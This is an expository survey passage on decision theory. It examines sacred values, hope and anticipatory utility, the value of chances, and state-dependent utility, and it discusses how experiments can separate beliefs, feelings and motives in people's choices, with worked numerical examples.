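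Berns and colleagues also scanned the brains of 32 participants as they read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in two areas that earlier studies had linked to judging right and wrong and to retrieving rules. Statements they later put up for sale produced more activity in areas linked to weighing costs and benefits. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* found a related pattern in supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, an associate of Al-Qaeda, who had less activity in a region involved in deliberate control when they made decisions about sacred values.

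Berns and colleagues interpreted their results as showing that people process sacred values as rules rather than as utilities. This claim is about how people think, and does not establish which axioms their choices satisfy. For example, someone who follows the rule "never sell a friend's secret" makes the same choices as someone with lexicographic preferences who ranks loyalty first. It is also unclear how widely the results apply. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, declines to extend findings about sacred values to religious and political commitments in general.

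### Willingness to fight and room to settle

Some of the researchers who ran the earlier laboratory studies call such values "pseudo-sacred", because people will give them up for a good enough reason, such as saving many lives. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that in real conflicts people fight and die for them, and sometimes sacrifice their families. These sacrifices show that some people value a cause more than their own lives, but not that they value it infinitely. Someone who assigns a utility of 1,000 to her life and 5,000 to her country's freedom would make the same sacrifice while satisfying every axiom of expected-utility theory.

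In January 2025, after 15 months of war, Atran's team surveyed 500 people in Gaza. About a fifth both held Islamic law to be a sacred value and felt completely at one with Palestine, and this group was the most willing to make major sacrifices, including fighting and dying. A 2025 survey of 613 reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an invasion of Taiwan found a similar combination in 49% of them, with democracy as the sacred value. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran call such people devoted actors. The surveys do not show whether devoted actors would accept a small risk to what they hold sacred, so it is unclear whether they give those values absolute priority or only very great weight.

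Atran's interviews with political leaders are more informative about refusals to compare. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal without a right of return and became angry when Atran's team added American aid to it. "We do not sell ourselves for any amount," he said. When they suggested an Israeli apology for 1948 instead, he called it important "as a beginning", but said something also had to be done about the houses and land. He and other Hamas leaders indicated that they could keep the right of return as a principle while accepting an apology, the return of a small number of refugees, and payments to people who had suffered losses. Atran acknowledges that they may have been posturing. If they were sincere, they would have accepted money as redress for a wrong, but not in exchange for giving up the right.

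## Hope and other feelings about uncertain outcomes

Hope needs uncertainty. A patient who leaves her test results unopened over a weekend can hope for good news only until she reads the letter. Loyalty can continue after the outcome is known, as when a striker stands by her colleagues after she knows they have lost, or Ruth keeps her friend's secret whatever she learns about him. How much a person hopes may also depend on the odds. This is awkward for expected-utility theory, which multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability but does not normally let the probability affect the utility.

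### Hope and despair at the same odds

Most philosophers who write about hope start from the "standard account". In J. P. Day's 1969 version, a person hopes for something if and only if she wishes for it and thinks it has some probability, however small. R. S. Downie's 1963 version also rules out hoping for something that is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) distinguishes hope from optimism, because someone can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. Hope can also concern the past. Bovens's *Hope* (2021) gives the example of hoping that a soldier who died behind enemy lines was not tortured.

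If the standard account is right, expected-utility theory already includes hope. The formula multiplies how much a person wants something by how likely she thinks it is, so a modeller would not need to add anything.

Many philosophers reject the account because two people can agree on both numbers while only one of them hopes. Milona's *Finding Hope* quotes Ariel Meirav's example of a husband who comes home with a lottery ticket. He and his wife want the money equally and agree that the chance of winning is one in 100,000, but only he is full of hope. In Meirav's description of the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, the prisoners Andy and Red are equally eager to escape and agree that it is possible, but Andy lives in hope while Red despairs and thinks that hoping would threaten his sanity.

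A related objection is that the account cannot explain why some hopes matter so much more than others. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, describes Adrienne Martin's example of two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a drug trial that offers each a less than 1% chance of a cure. They want the cure equally and accept the odds. Both hope for a cure, but Alan joined mainly to help future patients. Bess joined because she hopes to be cured, and that possibility keeps her going.

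Bovens thinks the standard account leaves out mental imagery. Someone who would like a favourite singer to perform nearby, but never thinks about it, is not hoping for a concert. She starts to hope when she imagines the songs and the crowd. This would explain the lottery couple if the husband daydreams about the money and his wife does not. But Milona doubts that Red could escape despair just by picturing himself free.

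Philip Pettit suggests that a hopeful person acts as if what she wants will happen, or is likely to, much as a cautious person acts as if a danger were likely. But Bess might hope fervently for a cure and still prepare for her death to spare her family trouble. On Martin's own account, Bess sees the odds accurately but treats them as good enough to permit planning and daydreaming, and treats her wish for a cure as a reason to do both. Critics reply that people sometimes have hopes they disown, such as getting back together with an abusive partner.

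Milona defends a revised version of the standard account, in which the belief that something is possible must directly influence the desire for it. A sports fan may admit that her team has a chance and still despair, because her desire is influenced instead by her outright belief that the team will lose. She may not even want to watch. If Milona is right, hope needs no third ingredient besides belief and desire. But a probability and a utility still do not show whether a person hopes, because they represent only the strength of her belief and desire, not whether the belief influences the desire.

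### Hope as a means and for its own sake

Some of hope's value is instrumental. If hoping makes a patient do her exercises and raises her chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, that benefit is worth a tenth of the difference in utility between recovering and not recovering. A narrow model can include it without a term for hope.

Bovens argues that hope can also help people take good risks. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused to play once but was willing to play 100 times. Over 100 bets, he would lose money only if he lost at least 67 of them, and the probability of that is less than one in 2,000. Each bet gains $50 on average, so someone who turns down every such bet because she fears the loss will probably end up poorer. Hope draws her attention to the gain. Hope can also do harm by leading someone to stay with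 a drinker who will not change, or to overestimate the odds.

Hope can have value even when a person can do nothing about the outcome. Bovens argues that imagining a good result is pleasant in itself, and that spending mental energy on another person's wellbeing is part of loving them. A mother who hopes her son's flight went smoothly cannot affect the flight, but her hope is one way of caring about him. Other philosophers suggest that some hopes are part of a person's identity. A supporter who refuses to bet against her team may also want to hope for victory without any hope of a payout if they lose.

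The pleasure of hoping is followed by disappointment if the hope fails. Bovens compares this disappointment to having something taken away, because the person has already enjoyed the thing in imagination. A full account of anticipatory utility, the utility people get from their feelings before they know an uncertain outcome, would have to subtract this later pain.

### A hope term that depends on the odds

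Suppose a woman has a lottery ticket with a 2% chance of winning, and the draw is on Friday. On Monday, the organisers eliminate half the tickets at random. If hers is still in the draw, its chance of winning rises to 4%; otherwise it falls to zero. She can find out on Monday whether her ticket was eliminated, or hear nothing until Friday.

Say that her enjoyment of hope during the week equals the square root of the chance she thinks she has. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the organisers held the whole draw on Monday and told her the result.

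| | Her chance during the week | Hope | Average hope | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear nothing until Friday | 2% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 2% |
| Hear on Monday whether the ticket survived | 4% or 0%, equally likely | 0.2 or 0 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Hear the final result on Monday | 100% (one time in 50) or 0% | 1 or 0 | 0.02 | 2% |

She prefers to hear nothing until Friday. Her chance of winning is the same under every option, so a narrow model gives each one an expected utility of 0.02 × u(win) + 0.98 × u(lose). The model therefore can't represent her preference, whatever utilities it assigns to winning and losing.

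Her preference depends on the shape of the curve as well as on her enjoyment of hope. A square root rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so she loses more enjoyment when her chance falls from 2% to zero than she gains when it rises to 4%. If her enjoyment were proportional to the chance, she would be indifferent between waiting and hearing on Monday. If it equalled the square of the chance, she would want to know, because waiting would give her 0.0004 and hearing on Monday would give her an average of 0.0008.

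The square root also affects how many tickets she buys. A first ticket with a 2% chance adds 0.141 to her hope, but a second adds only 0.059. Someone who buys lottery tickets mostly to daydream may therefore stop at one, even though a second would improve her chance of winning as much as the first did.

A broad model can treat "lost after a hopeful week" and "lost after a hopeless week" as different outcomes, but this brings back the problem of impossible options. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would require her to rank an even gamble between "won after a week with a 2% chance" and "lost after a week with a 2% chance". That gamble is impossible because it would give her a 50% chance of winning, not 2%.

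### When people find out

The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus dealt with timing without mentioning feelings. Their *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978) gives axioms for people whose choices between lotteries depend on when the uncertainty ends, and shows that a single utility function on payoffs cannot represent those choices.

Their model works backwards from Friday's draw. The modeller first calculates the draw's expected utility for each thing the woman with the ticket might have heard on Monday. He then applies a curve to each result and averages over Monday's possible announcements. If winning has a utility of 1, losing 0, and the curve is a square root, this gives the same numbers as the table, but they now measure the whole value of each option, including the prize. She prefers late news if the curve flattens out and early news if it steepens.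 If it is a straight line, timing makes no difference and the model reduces to the ordinary formula.

The woman can still obey independence when she compares lotteries that resolve on the same day. She gives up the assumption that lotteries with the same final odds are equally good. That assumption is easy to miss in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem because the theorem describes a lottery only by its outcomes and their probabilities.

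People also have practical reasons to want early news. If the woman hears on Monday that she has won, she can cancel the overtime she had planned to work. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this planning value from the "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution that the Kreps–Porteus model includes. Someone who likes hoping may still want to know at once if she has plans to make, so measuring hope requires separating the two.

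A woman who puts off hearing news to keep hoping could have the same curve as a man who puts it off because he dreads a bad result, so we can't tell from the curve alone which feeling is behind it.

### Mental states as prizes

In 2001, the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed psychological expected utility, a model that explicitly includes feelings about uncertain outcomes. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) describes it as a model in which a person's utility in a first period depends partly on her beliefs about what will happen in a second. The prizes in her lotteries therefore include mental states as well as material results.

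In this model, hearing on Monday whether the ticket survived gives the woman an even chance of "a week at 4%" or "a week at zero", while waiting gives her "a week at 2%" for certain. She can rank these prizes and satisfy all the usual axioms. Eliaz and Spiegler compare a person's belief to her wealth and news to a fair bet, because news can move her belief up or down but leaves it the same on average. People whose utility from belief flattens out dislike news, just as people whose utility from money flattens out dislike fair bets.

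The model keeps the expected-utility axioms by redefining the prizes, so it is another redescription. It is less arbitrary than adding regret to the prizes after seeing a surprising choice, because a single curve has to fit the woman's attitude to every piece of news about the ticket.

Caplin and Leahy found that anticipatory feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose the lottery prize is worth 1,000 units to the woman, and hoping during the week gives her units equal to 100 times the square root of her chance of winning. The ticket is worth 20 units for the prize and 14.1 for the hope. On Friday morning, just before the draw, a neighbour will offer her 25 units for it. Assume that looking forward to this sure payment gives her no pleasure.

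On Monday, she wants to keep the ticket, because 34.1 is more than 25. Her tastes are the same on Friday morning, but she has already enjoyed the hope, so the ticket is worth only 20 and she sells it. If she foresees this on Monday, she cannot spend the week hoping to win, because she knows she will have sold the ticket before the draw. She would be better off if she could commit to refusing the neighbour's offer.

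### Information that cannot affect a decision

Researchers can look for anticipatory utility by offering people information they cannot use. In a narrow model, such information is worthless, so nobody should pay to get it or to avoid it. Medical tests provide weaker evidence because the results can affect treatment, but they show that some people strongly prefer not to know. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study in which people had blood tests for mutations that increase susceptibility to breast cancer, and 46% declined the results.

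In *Hope*, Chew and Ho (1994) defined hope as enjoyment in delaying the resolution of uncertainty and tested several theories of people's attitudes to the timing of that resolution. Their data supported a model that works backwards, like that of Kreps and Porteus, but evaluates the remaining uncertainty with a more flexible rule than expected utility.

More recent experiments also varied which kind of news would be conclusive. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, 2023) compared positively and negatively skewed information. Suppose each person has an even chance of winning a prize. A positively skewed source tells half the winners that they have won and gives everyone else the same discouraging message, which lowers their chance to one in three. A negatively skewed source tells half the losers that they have lost and gives everyone else the same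 encouraging message, which raises their chance to two in three.

We can work out what two curves predict. One is the square root from the lottery example. The other is the cube of the chance, which stays low until a person is nearly sure of winning and then rises steeply.

| Information | Possible chances after the news | Average of square root | Average of cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.707 | 0.125 |
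| Positively skewed | 100% (a quarter of the time) or 33% | 0.683 | 0.278 |
| Negatively skewed | 0% (a quarter of the time) or 67% | 0.612 | 0.222 |
| Complete | 100% or 0%, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The online appendix to *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* reports that 65% of participants in the first wave and 75% in the second chose complete information over none. When other participants chose between the two skewed sources, 82% in the first wave and 76% in the second preferred the positively skewed one. The square root predicts only the preference for positive skew, while the cube predicts both preferences. Most participants did not behave like the woman with the lottery ticket. They may have disliked suspense more than they enjoyed hope, or they may have been curious.

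Masatlioglu and colleagues found the same preference for positive skew in field studies, where the information was relevant to decisions or to people's opinion of themselves. In *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, Gauriot, Liu and colleagues reproduced the results from the original data and confirmed them with other statistical tests.

The people who did refuse accurate information fit the square-root curve better. According to the University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?*, almost all of them also refused negatively skewed sources, but a substantial proportion would accept positively skewed ones. On the square-root curve, positively skewed news reduces a person's hope by only 0.024, compared with 0.095 for negatively skewed news and 0.207 for complete information. If knowing more were worth 0.05 to her for some other reason,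 she would accept the positively skewed news and refuse the other two.

### What choices of information do not reveal

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler found two limits on what this kind of model can do. They assumed that people are Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. A Bayesian's belief before some news always equals the average of the beliefs she might hold after it.

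One limit is that people's choices about information do not show which result they want to believe in. Suppose a company draws lots for a posting overseas, and one employee likes daydreaming about it but would hate to go. Believing he has a chance p of being picked gives him utility √p − 2p, which is 0 if he is sure he will stay and −1 if he is sure he will go. If his chance is 2%, waiting until Friday gives him 0.101, while hearing on Monday whether he is still in the draw gives him an average of 0.06. He prefers waiting by 0.041, exactly as the woman with the lottery ticket does. The −2p term does not affect his choice because his chance averages 2% either way, so the term lowers both figures by 0.04.

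Golman and Loewenstein draw the related conclusion that enjoying good news and disliking bad news does not by itself give someone a reason to seek information about events that are likely to turn out well. Her present mood already reflects her expectation that they will.

The model also cannot explain some familiar behaviour. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a patient who wants accurate tests when he is fairly sure that he is healthy and avoids them when he is fairly sure that he is ill. Suppose he is 99% sure he is healthy and prefers a complete test to any less accurate one. A partial test would clear him 98% of the time and otherwise leave him with a 50% chance of being healthy. The complete test gives him the same information as taking the partial test and then, if it does not clear him, learning whether he is healthy. Since he prefers the complete test, he must also want to know the truth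 when his chance of being healthy is 50%. The same argument works for a chance of 10%, or any other. So a Bayesian patient who always wants full information when he is confident cannot also prefer to avoid it when he is pessimistic.

They also consider a reader who ranks a newspaper biased towards her own politics first, an objective one second, and one biased the other way last. She seems to be protecting a belief she enjoys, but the model rules out a general preference of this kind too.

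Eliaz and Spiegler leave open the possibility that feelings influence how people seek information, and they consider three ways to change the model. The first is to replace expected utility with a different rule, but they see no convincing reason to choose any particular one. The second is to let utility depend on what the person believed before the news as well as after it. But that earlier belief was itself the result of still earlier news, so it is unclear how far back the model should go, and no choice would reveal how the person ranks the same belief reached from different starting points. The third, which they favour, is to drop the assumption that people are Bayesian. This seems reasonable for hope, since Bovens warns that hoping makes wishful thinking harder to resist.

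These limits apply to choices between sources of information, and other choices can reveal more. A woman who buys a lottery ticket changes her chance of winning, not just what she knows about it. A researcher could compare what she would pay for a ticket drawn immediately, which leaves no time for hope, with what she would pay for the same ticket drawn a week later. The difference, after allowing for her dislike of waiting for money, would be an estimate of what the week of hope is worth to her.

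### Hope as a stance

All these models treat hope as an experience, like warmth or a pleasant taste. They fit Bovens's account best, because on his account hope involves mental imagery, which can be enjoyable. If hope is a way of relating to a possibility, a model that assigns utility to the feeling may be assigning it to the wrong thing.

A modeller could explain Bess's decision to join the drug trial by giving her a larger hope term than Alan's. But this implies that she joined partly for the pleasure of hoping, whereas she says she joined for the chance of a cure. On Martin's account, a pill that produced the same hopeful feeling would be no substitute for the trial, because it would give her no chance of a cure.

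A modeller could give the cure a higher utility for Bess, which would also lead her to join. But in Martin's example, Alan and Bess want the cure equally, so this would misrepresent a difference in hope as a difference in desire. It would also imply that Bess should pay more than Alan for a treatment that was certain to work. If she would pay the same, the higher utility is wrong. Pettit's account suggests changing the probability instead, so that she acts as if a cure were likely. But if she also prepares for her death, no single probability fits both decisions.

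Some hopes have no definite object. The philosopher Gabriel Marcel distinguished "I hope" from "I hope that". In his example, an invalid who hopes to be well by a certain date risks despair if he is still ill when it passes, but he can go on hoping in the broader sense if he sees that not everything is necessarily lost without a cure. Jonathan Lear describes a "radical hope" that something good will emerge even after all of a person's particular hopes have been destroyed. Cheshire Calhoun calls a similar attitude "basal hope", a general sense of the future that underlies particular hopes.

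To use expected-utility theory, a modeller must list the outcomes before assigning utilities to them. The list could include "something good that I cannot yet imagine", but a person who cannot say what would count as this outcome will struggle to compare it with anything else. Milona suggests that basal hope may have an object after all, such as the importance of continuing to live and plan. If so, a utility function could include it, perhaps as a high value on keeping future options open. The function would reproduce many of the hopeful person's choices without describing the outlook behind them.

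### Whether chances have value in themselves

In *How Valuable are Chances?*, the philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley (2015) offer a different way to let probabilities matter. They argue that people can rationally value chances for their own sake. They reject a principle they call Chance Neutrality, according to which a person who knows what happened should not care how likely it was.

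Chance Neutrality seems right in some cases. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) describes someone who finds a ticket from either a large lottery or a small one. Before the draw, she should hope it belongs to the small lottery, where it is more likely to win. Once she knows the ticket has won, it would be irrational to keep preferring that it came from the small lottery.

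Stefánsson and Bradley give two examples on the other side. Ann, an experienced mountaineer, does not want to be hurt, but she sees little value in a climb without risk. Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. If Bob loses the toss, he thinks this is far better than going without the watch under his father's original plan.

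A defender of Chance Neutrality could say that Ann really values excitement and pride. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that Ann is proud of facing the risk because she already values doing so, and that she would think a simulated climb far less valuable than a real one even if it were just as exciting. In Bob's case, having a chance at the watch is part of being treated fairly rather than a means to it.

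They also show how Chance Neutrality is connected to the expected-utility formula. Let L be a lottery that gives each possible result Wᵢ a chance of αᵢ. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of L is an average over the ways it could turn out:

V(L) = Σ P(Wᵢ given L) × V(L and Wᵢ).

A widely accepted rule, which David Lewis called the Principal Principle, says that a person who knows the chances should match her degrees of belief to them. This lets us replace P(Wᵢ given L) with αᵢ. Chance Neutrality says that the lottery adds nothing once the result is known, so V(L and Wᵢ) is just V(Wᵢ). Together they give

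V(L) = Σ αᵢ × V(Wᵢ),

which is the expected-utility formula. Anyone who accepts the Principal Principle but rejects the formula must therefore reject Chance Neutrality.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject the formula as a requirement of rationality, partly because of a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If the formula applies to her total wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. It seems reasonable to refuse the first bet but absurd to refuse every version of the second. A defender of the formula could respond by denying that people care only about their total wealth. Someone who finds the case of the winning ticket compelling could also reverse the whole argument and take it as support for the formula.

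They propose including the chances in the description of each outcome. "No watch after a fair toss" and "no watch and never a chance of one" can then have different values. They describe this redescription as principled because it follows a general rule instead of making a separate adjustment for each case. It still rules out some choices. For example, if Alice cares only about winning $100, she must prefer a 30% chance of winning it to a 20% chance. Someone can also reject Chance Neutrality without rejecting independence.

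Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, so that each additional percentage point is worth less than the one before. He uses this to explain why many people prefer bets with known odds in Ellsberg's urn puzzle. The same idea can produce a curve like the one in the lottery example, which would explain why a woman might value a first ticket more than a second without referring to her feelings.

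To find out whether people value the chance or the feeling, we can ask about chances they do not know they have. If Bob's father tossed the coin while Bob was asleep, Bob could not have hoped during the toss, but he would still have had a fair chance and might be satisfied when he heard about it. A forgotten lottery ticket also gives its owner a 2% chance all week, but if she found it after the draw and learned that it had lost, she would probably not feel that the chance had done her any good.

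## What choices can and cannot reveal about values

A woman who buys a lottery ticket may enjoy the hope or value the chance itself, and the purchase does not show which. Identity and loyalty raise the same problem. A model with a loyalty term in its utility function may fit everything a supporter has done, but a model without that term may fit just as well if it attributes different beliefs to the supporter.

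### What a fan's betting odds show

Suppose a fan will risk up to $1.50 on her team for every dollar she stands to win. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether the team wins or loses, she must think it has a 60% chance of winning, because 0.6 × $1 = 0.4 × $1.50. But a dollar may be worth less to her after a win, when she is already happy, than after a defeat, when it would help to cheer her up. If it is worth half as much after a win, the same bet implies that she puts the chance at 75%, because 0.75 × 0.5 × $1 = 0.25 × $1.50. If a dollar were instead worth twice as much after a win, because she would want money to celebrate with, the bet would imply that she puts the chance at only 43%.

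Economists call utility state-dependent if the same prize is worth more in one state than in another. A state is one of the ways an uncertain matter could turn out.

Offering the fan more bets would not reveal how likely the fan thinks a win is. Tsakas (2025) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* that we can replace the probability p of any state with another probability q, as long as we multiply the utility of every prize in that state by p/q. Since q × (p/q) × u = p × u, the expected utility of every bet stays the same. For example, we can raise the probability of a win that we attribute to the fan from 60% to 75% if we multiply the utility of money by 0.8 after a win and by 1.6 after a defeat. This halves the value of a dollar after a win relative to its value after a defeat.

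Observing her choices after the match would not settle the question either. She might work an hour's overtime for $20 after a defeat but refuse after a win, and this may be because winning makes work more annoying, not because it makes money less useful to her. And if a good mood halved the importance of everything, she would make the same trades after either result, so her choices would not reveal the change.

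Some kinds of state dependence do show up in bets. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, imagines a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two results equally likely. In one version, he would become more cautious if she died, so the utility of money equals its amount if she lives and its square root if she dies. With a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives (expected utility 10) than on her death (expected utility 5). With a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). The size of the prize should not affect which event he thinks more likely, so an observer who sees the switch has reason not to infer his beliefs from his bets.

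In another version, Smith would still enjoy money if she died, but every dollar half as much. He thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, but he bets on her survival at 2 to 1, as if the chance were 67%. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so an observer cannot tell from them that he believes the chance is 50%.

Savage's theorem therefore derives a person's exact probabilities from her choices only if we assume that her utility does not depend on the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli (2019) quotes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, calls this assumption a convention that the axioms do not imply. Savage knew about the difficulty from his correspondence with Robert Aumann. He thought it serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

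### Evidence that would separate belief from value

The economist Jacques Drèze points out that probabilities and the scales of state-dependent utilities enter the formula only as products, so a researcher needs something that changes the probabilities to tell the two apart. The person's own actions or new information can do this. In Drèze's example, a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. The sailor can take on a volunteer crew, which makes a broken mast less likely, and he can wait for tomorrow's forecast.

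Suppose a side payment would give the sailor $500 after minor damage and $2,000 after a broken mast. The crew shifts probability from one kind of damage to the other. If he values the payment equally with or without the crew, $500 after minor damage must be worth as much to him as $2,000 after a broken mast. The forecast allows a similar comparison between a storm and calm weather. Drèze acknowledges that the full conditions are strict. In his model, for example, having the crew on board must not change how the sailor ranks prizes once he knows what the storm did.

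A fan usually cannot influence a match, but Tsakas proposes a method that does not require her to. It adds a second uncertain matter, the proxy, that she does not care about once she knows the result. Suppose a coach will toss a coin to choose between a good goalkeeper and a weak one. We ask the fan to choose among bets on who will play, all of which pay only if the team wins. Whatever a dollar is worth to her after a win, it is worth the same in all of these bets, so they reveal how likely she thinks it is that the good goalkeeper played, given a win. Say this is two-thirds, and that similar bets paying only after a defeat give one-quarter. The coin gives the good goalkeeper a 50% chance overall, so if P is her belief in a win,

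P × 2/3 + (1 − P) × 1/4 = 1/2,

and P is 60%. Had the first figure been seven-twelfths, P would have been 75%.

The method fails if the fan thinks the goalkeepers are equally good, or if one is her favourite and she wants him to play whatever the result. In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may be receiving either an experimental drug or a placebo. The method assumes only that, once she knows how he is, she does not care which treatment he had. This is easier to believe than the assumption that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. The method may also suit research on loyalty, because when every bet on offer pays only after a defeat, a fan's dislike of profiting from defeat gives her no reason to choose one bet over another.

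Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, instead ask people to rank combinations of prizes and states. In their example, a football supporter must be able to compare watching in the stadium when it rains with watching at home when it is sunny. We could ask the betting fan to imagine that her team has an even chance, and to choose between an extra $20 after a win and an extra $10 after a defeat. If she is indifferent, a dollar is worth half as much to her after a win as after a defeat, and her real betting odds of 1.5 to 1 imply that she believes her team has a 75% chance of winning.

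Nobody can choose the weather, and Karni and Schmeidler admit that some of these choices are hard to imagine in real life. They reply that people sometimes choose between different odds of the same event. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her chance of dying. In 2015, Baccelli concluded that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. In 2019, he argued that, under some assumptions, choices alone can reveal the beliefs of people who depart from expected utility. The problem would then affect expected-utility models more than their rivals.

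### Four explanations for one refusal

Joan supports a team with a 60% chance of winning. She refuses a bet that costs $2 and pays $10 if the team loses, although she would gain 0.4 × $10 − $2 = $2 on average. There are at least four possible explanations for her refusal.

She may feel that betting against her team would make her less of a supporter, a loss of identity utility worth $3 to her. She may not mind the bet itself but think there is a 50% chance that her friends would find out, and that their scorn would be as bad as losing $6. She may wrongly believe that her team has only a 10% chance of losing. In each case, the bet is worth −$1 to her. Or she may have a rule against gambling and never have considered the odds.

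The table shows how Joan would respond to four changes under each explanation. In the last column, she can also choose a second bet, which costs $2 and pays $10 if her team wins.

| Reason for refusing | Nobody will find out | She learns the real odds | The payout rises to $15 | She can also bet on her team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Bets on her team |
| Others' opinion | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Bets on her team |
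| Mistaken belief | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Bets on her team |
| Rule against gambling | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses both |

No single change separates all four explanations, but each produces a different row. The rows depend on the numbers. If the identity loss were worth $10, Joan would also refuse the $15 payout, and only the bet on her own team would distinguish her from someone who never gambles. If her rule were instead never to bet *against* her team, that bet would no longer help, and we could not tell the rule from a large identity loss without offering her much more money.

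People can also have several of these motives at once. Suppose Joan's identity loss and her fear of scorn are each equivalent to losing $1.50. Removing either would make her accept, so each seems to explain the whole refusal. If each were equivalent to losing $3, removing one would change nothing, and a researcher testing them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. An experimental control shows whether a refusal depended on a motive, but it doesn't measure how strong the motive was.

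### What each control removes

When choices are private, only the researcher and the person choosing know about them. In Oh's study of caste, privacy made little difference to which jobs the men refused. This is evidence against fear of what the neighbours would think as the main reason for the refusals, but identity, religious belief and rules of conduct remain possible reasons.

Researchers can ask people what they believe to account for mistaken beliefs, but state-dependent utility can distort the answers. Researchers often pay for accuracy. One common scheme pays $10 minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The fan believes her team has a 75% chance of winning and values a dollar half as much after a win as after a defeat. If she reports 75%, she gets $9.38 after a win and $4.38 after a defeat, which is worth 4.61 to her on average. If she reports 60%, she gets $8.40 after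 a win and $6.40 after a defeat, which is worth 4.75. She does best by reporting 60%, the same wrong figure that her bets suggest.

Asking a person about a belief can also change the decision that the belief is supposed to explain, if she can earn more overall by changing her choice to suit the question. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies how to ask without changing the decision, but it assumes that the researcher observes the utility function, which is what is in doubt in the fan's case.

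This difficulty affects some of the evidence for loyalty. Morewedge and colleagues adjusted their bets on Gore and Bush to each student's stated beliefs, but the two bets are equally good only if a dollar is worth the same to the student after either result. A Gore supporter who would enjoy money more after a victory would bet on Gore even without feeling loyal. This explanation seems less likely than loyalty, since most people need cheering up more after a defeat, but the bets do not rule it out.

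Stated beliefs can still be useful. *Measuring Belief-dependent Preferences without Data on Beliefs* (2023) used choices alone to estimate a range for how much people dislike falling short of what they think others expect of them. In some games, even the low end of the range was implausibly high, with participants apparently willing to pay at least three Danish crowns to avoid disappointing someone by one. Adding participants' stated beliefs produced a single estimate within the range, which the researchers took as a sign that biased reporting had little effect on those beliefs.

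Matching the odds, as in the comparison of a lottery with a tennis match, removes the effect of attitudes to risk. The prizes may still differ in value, because $100 may mean more to someone who has just beaten a rival than to someone who has won a lottery.

Varying the payment can measure how strong a person's motive for refusing is, by finding the amount at which she would accept. But it may also change what the offer means, since a large sum can look like a bribe or give her an excuse to do what she already wanted.

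Changing the menu of options can reveal motives that a single choice does not. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) derives people's beliefs, their preferences and how they revise their beliefs from choices between menus, where the options available later depend on what happens. A simpler test would be to ask Joan whether she would pay 50 cents never to receive the offer. If only placing the bet would hurt her, she could just refuse it, so she has no reason to pay. If she fears temptation, or dislikes having to refuse in front of her friends, she may prefer a menu without the bet. Adding an option can also mislead researchers, because the option itself may give her information, as the offer of cocaine did in Sen's example of the tea invitation.

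### Stated reasons and measured feelings

A researcher could ask Joan why she refused. She might say, "I couldn't do that to my team." That could be her real reason, a more flattering one than fear of her friends, or one she thought of afterwards. Mongin (2011), in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun*, discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same actions, and an observer who also uses people's words as evidence must make assumptions about how to interpret them.

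Mongin thinks decision theorists can overcome part of this problem by asking more specific questions. He adapts Savage's example of a cook who is making an omelette and has one more egg to add, which may be rotten. Suppose a rotten egg would disgust the cook so much that he would no longer care whether he had an omelette. If he must choose between having an omelette only if the egg is fresh and having one only if it is rotten, he will choose the first, even if he is almost sure the egg is rotten. An observer could wrongly conclude that he thinks the egg is probably fresh. Asking him whether he would prefer an omelette to none if the egg is fresh, and again if it is rotten, would prevent this mistake by revealing his indifference in the second case. Such answers are easier to interpret than an explanation in his own words, although he may still be wrong about how he would feel.

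Measuring feelings could help show what money is worth to people in different states. A researcher could give randomly chosen fans $10 after wins and after defeats, and see when it raised their happiness more. But a fan who is at 6 on a seven-point scale after a win has little room to rise, so money could seem worthless to her just because the scale ends. In the World Cup study, students who had won money on England's victories were no happier than those who had kept their £3. This could mean that money adds little after a win, the sums were too small, or the scale was too coarse.

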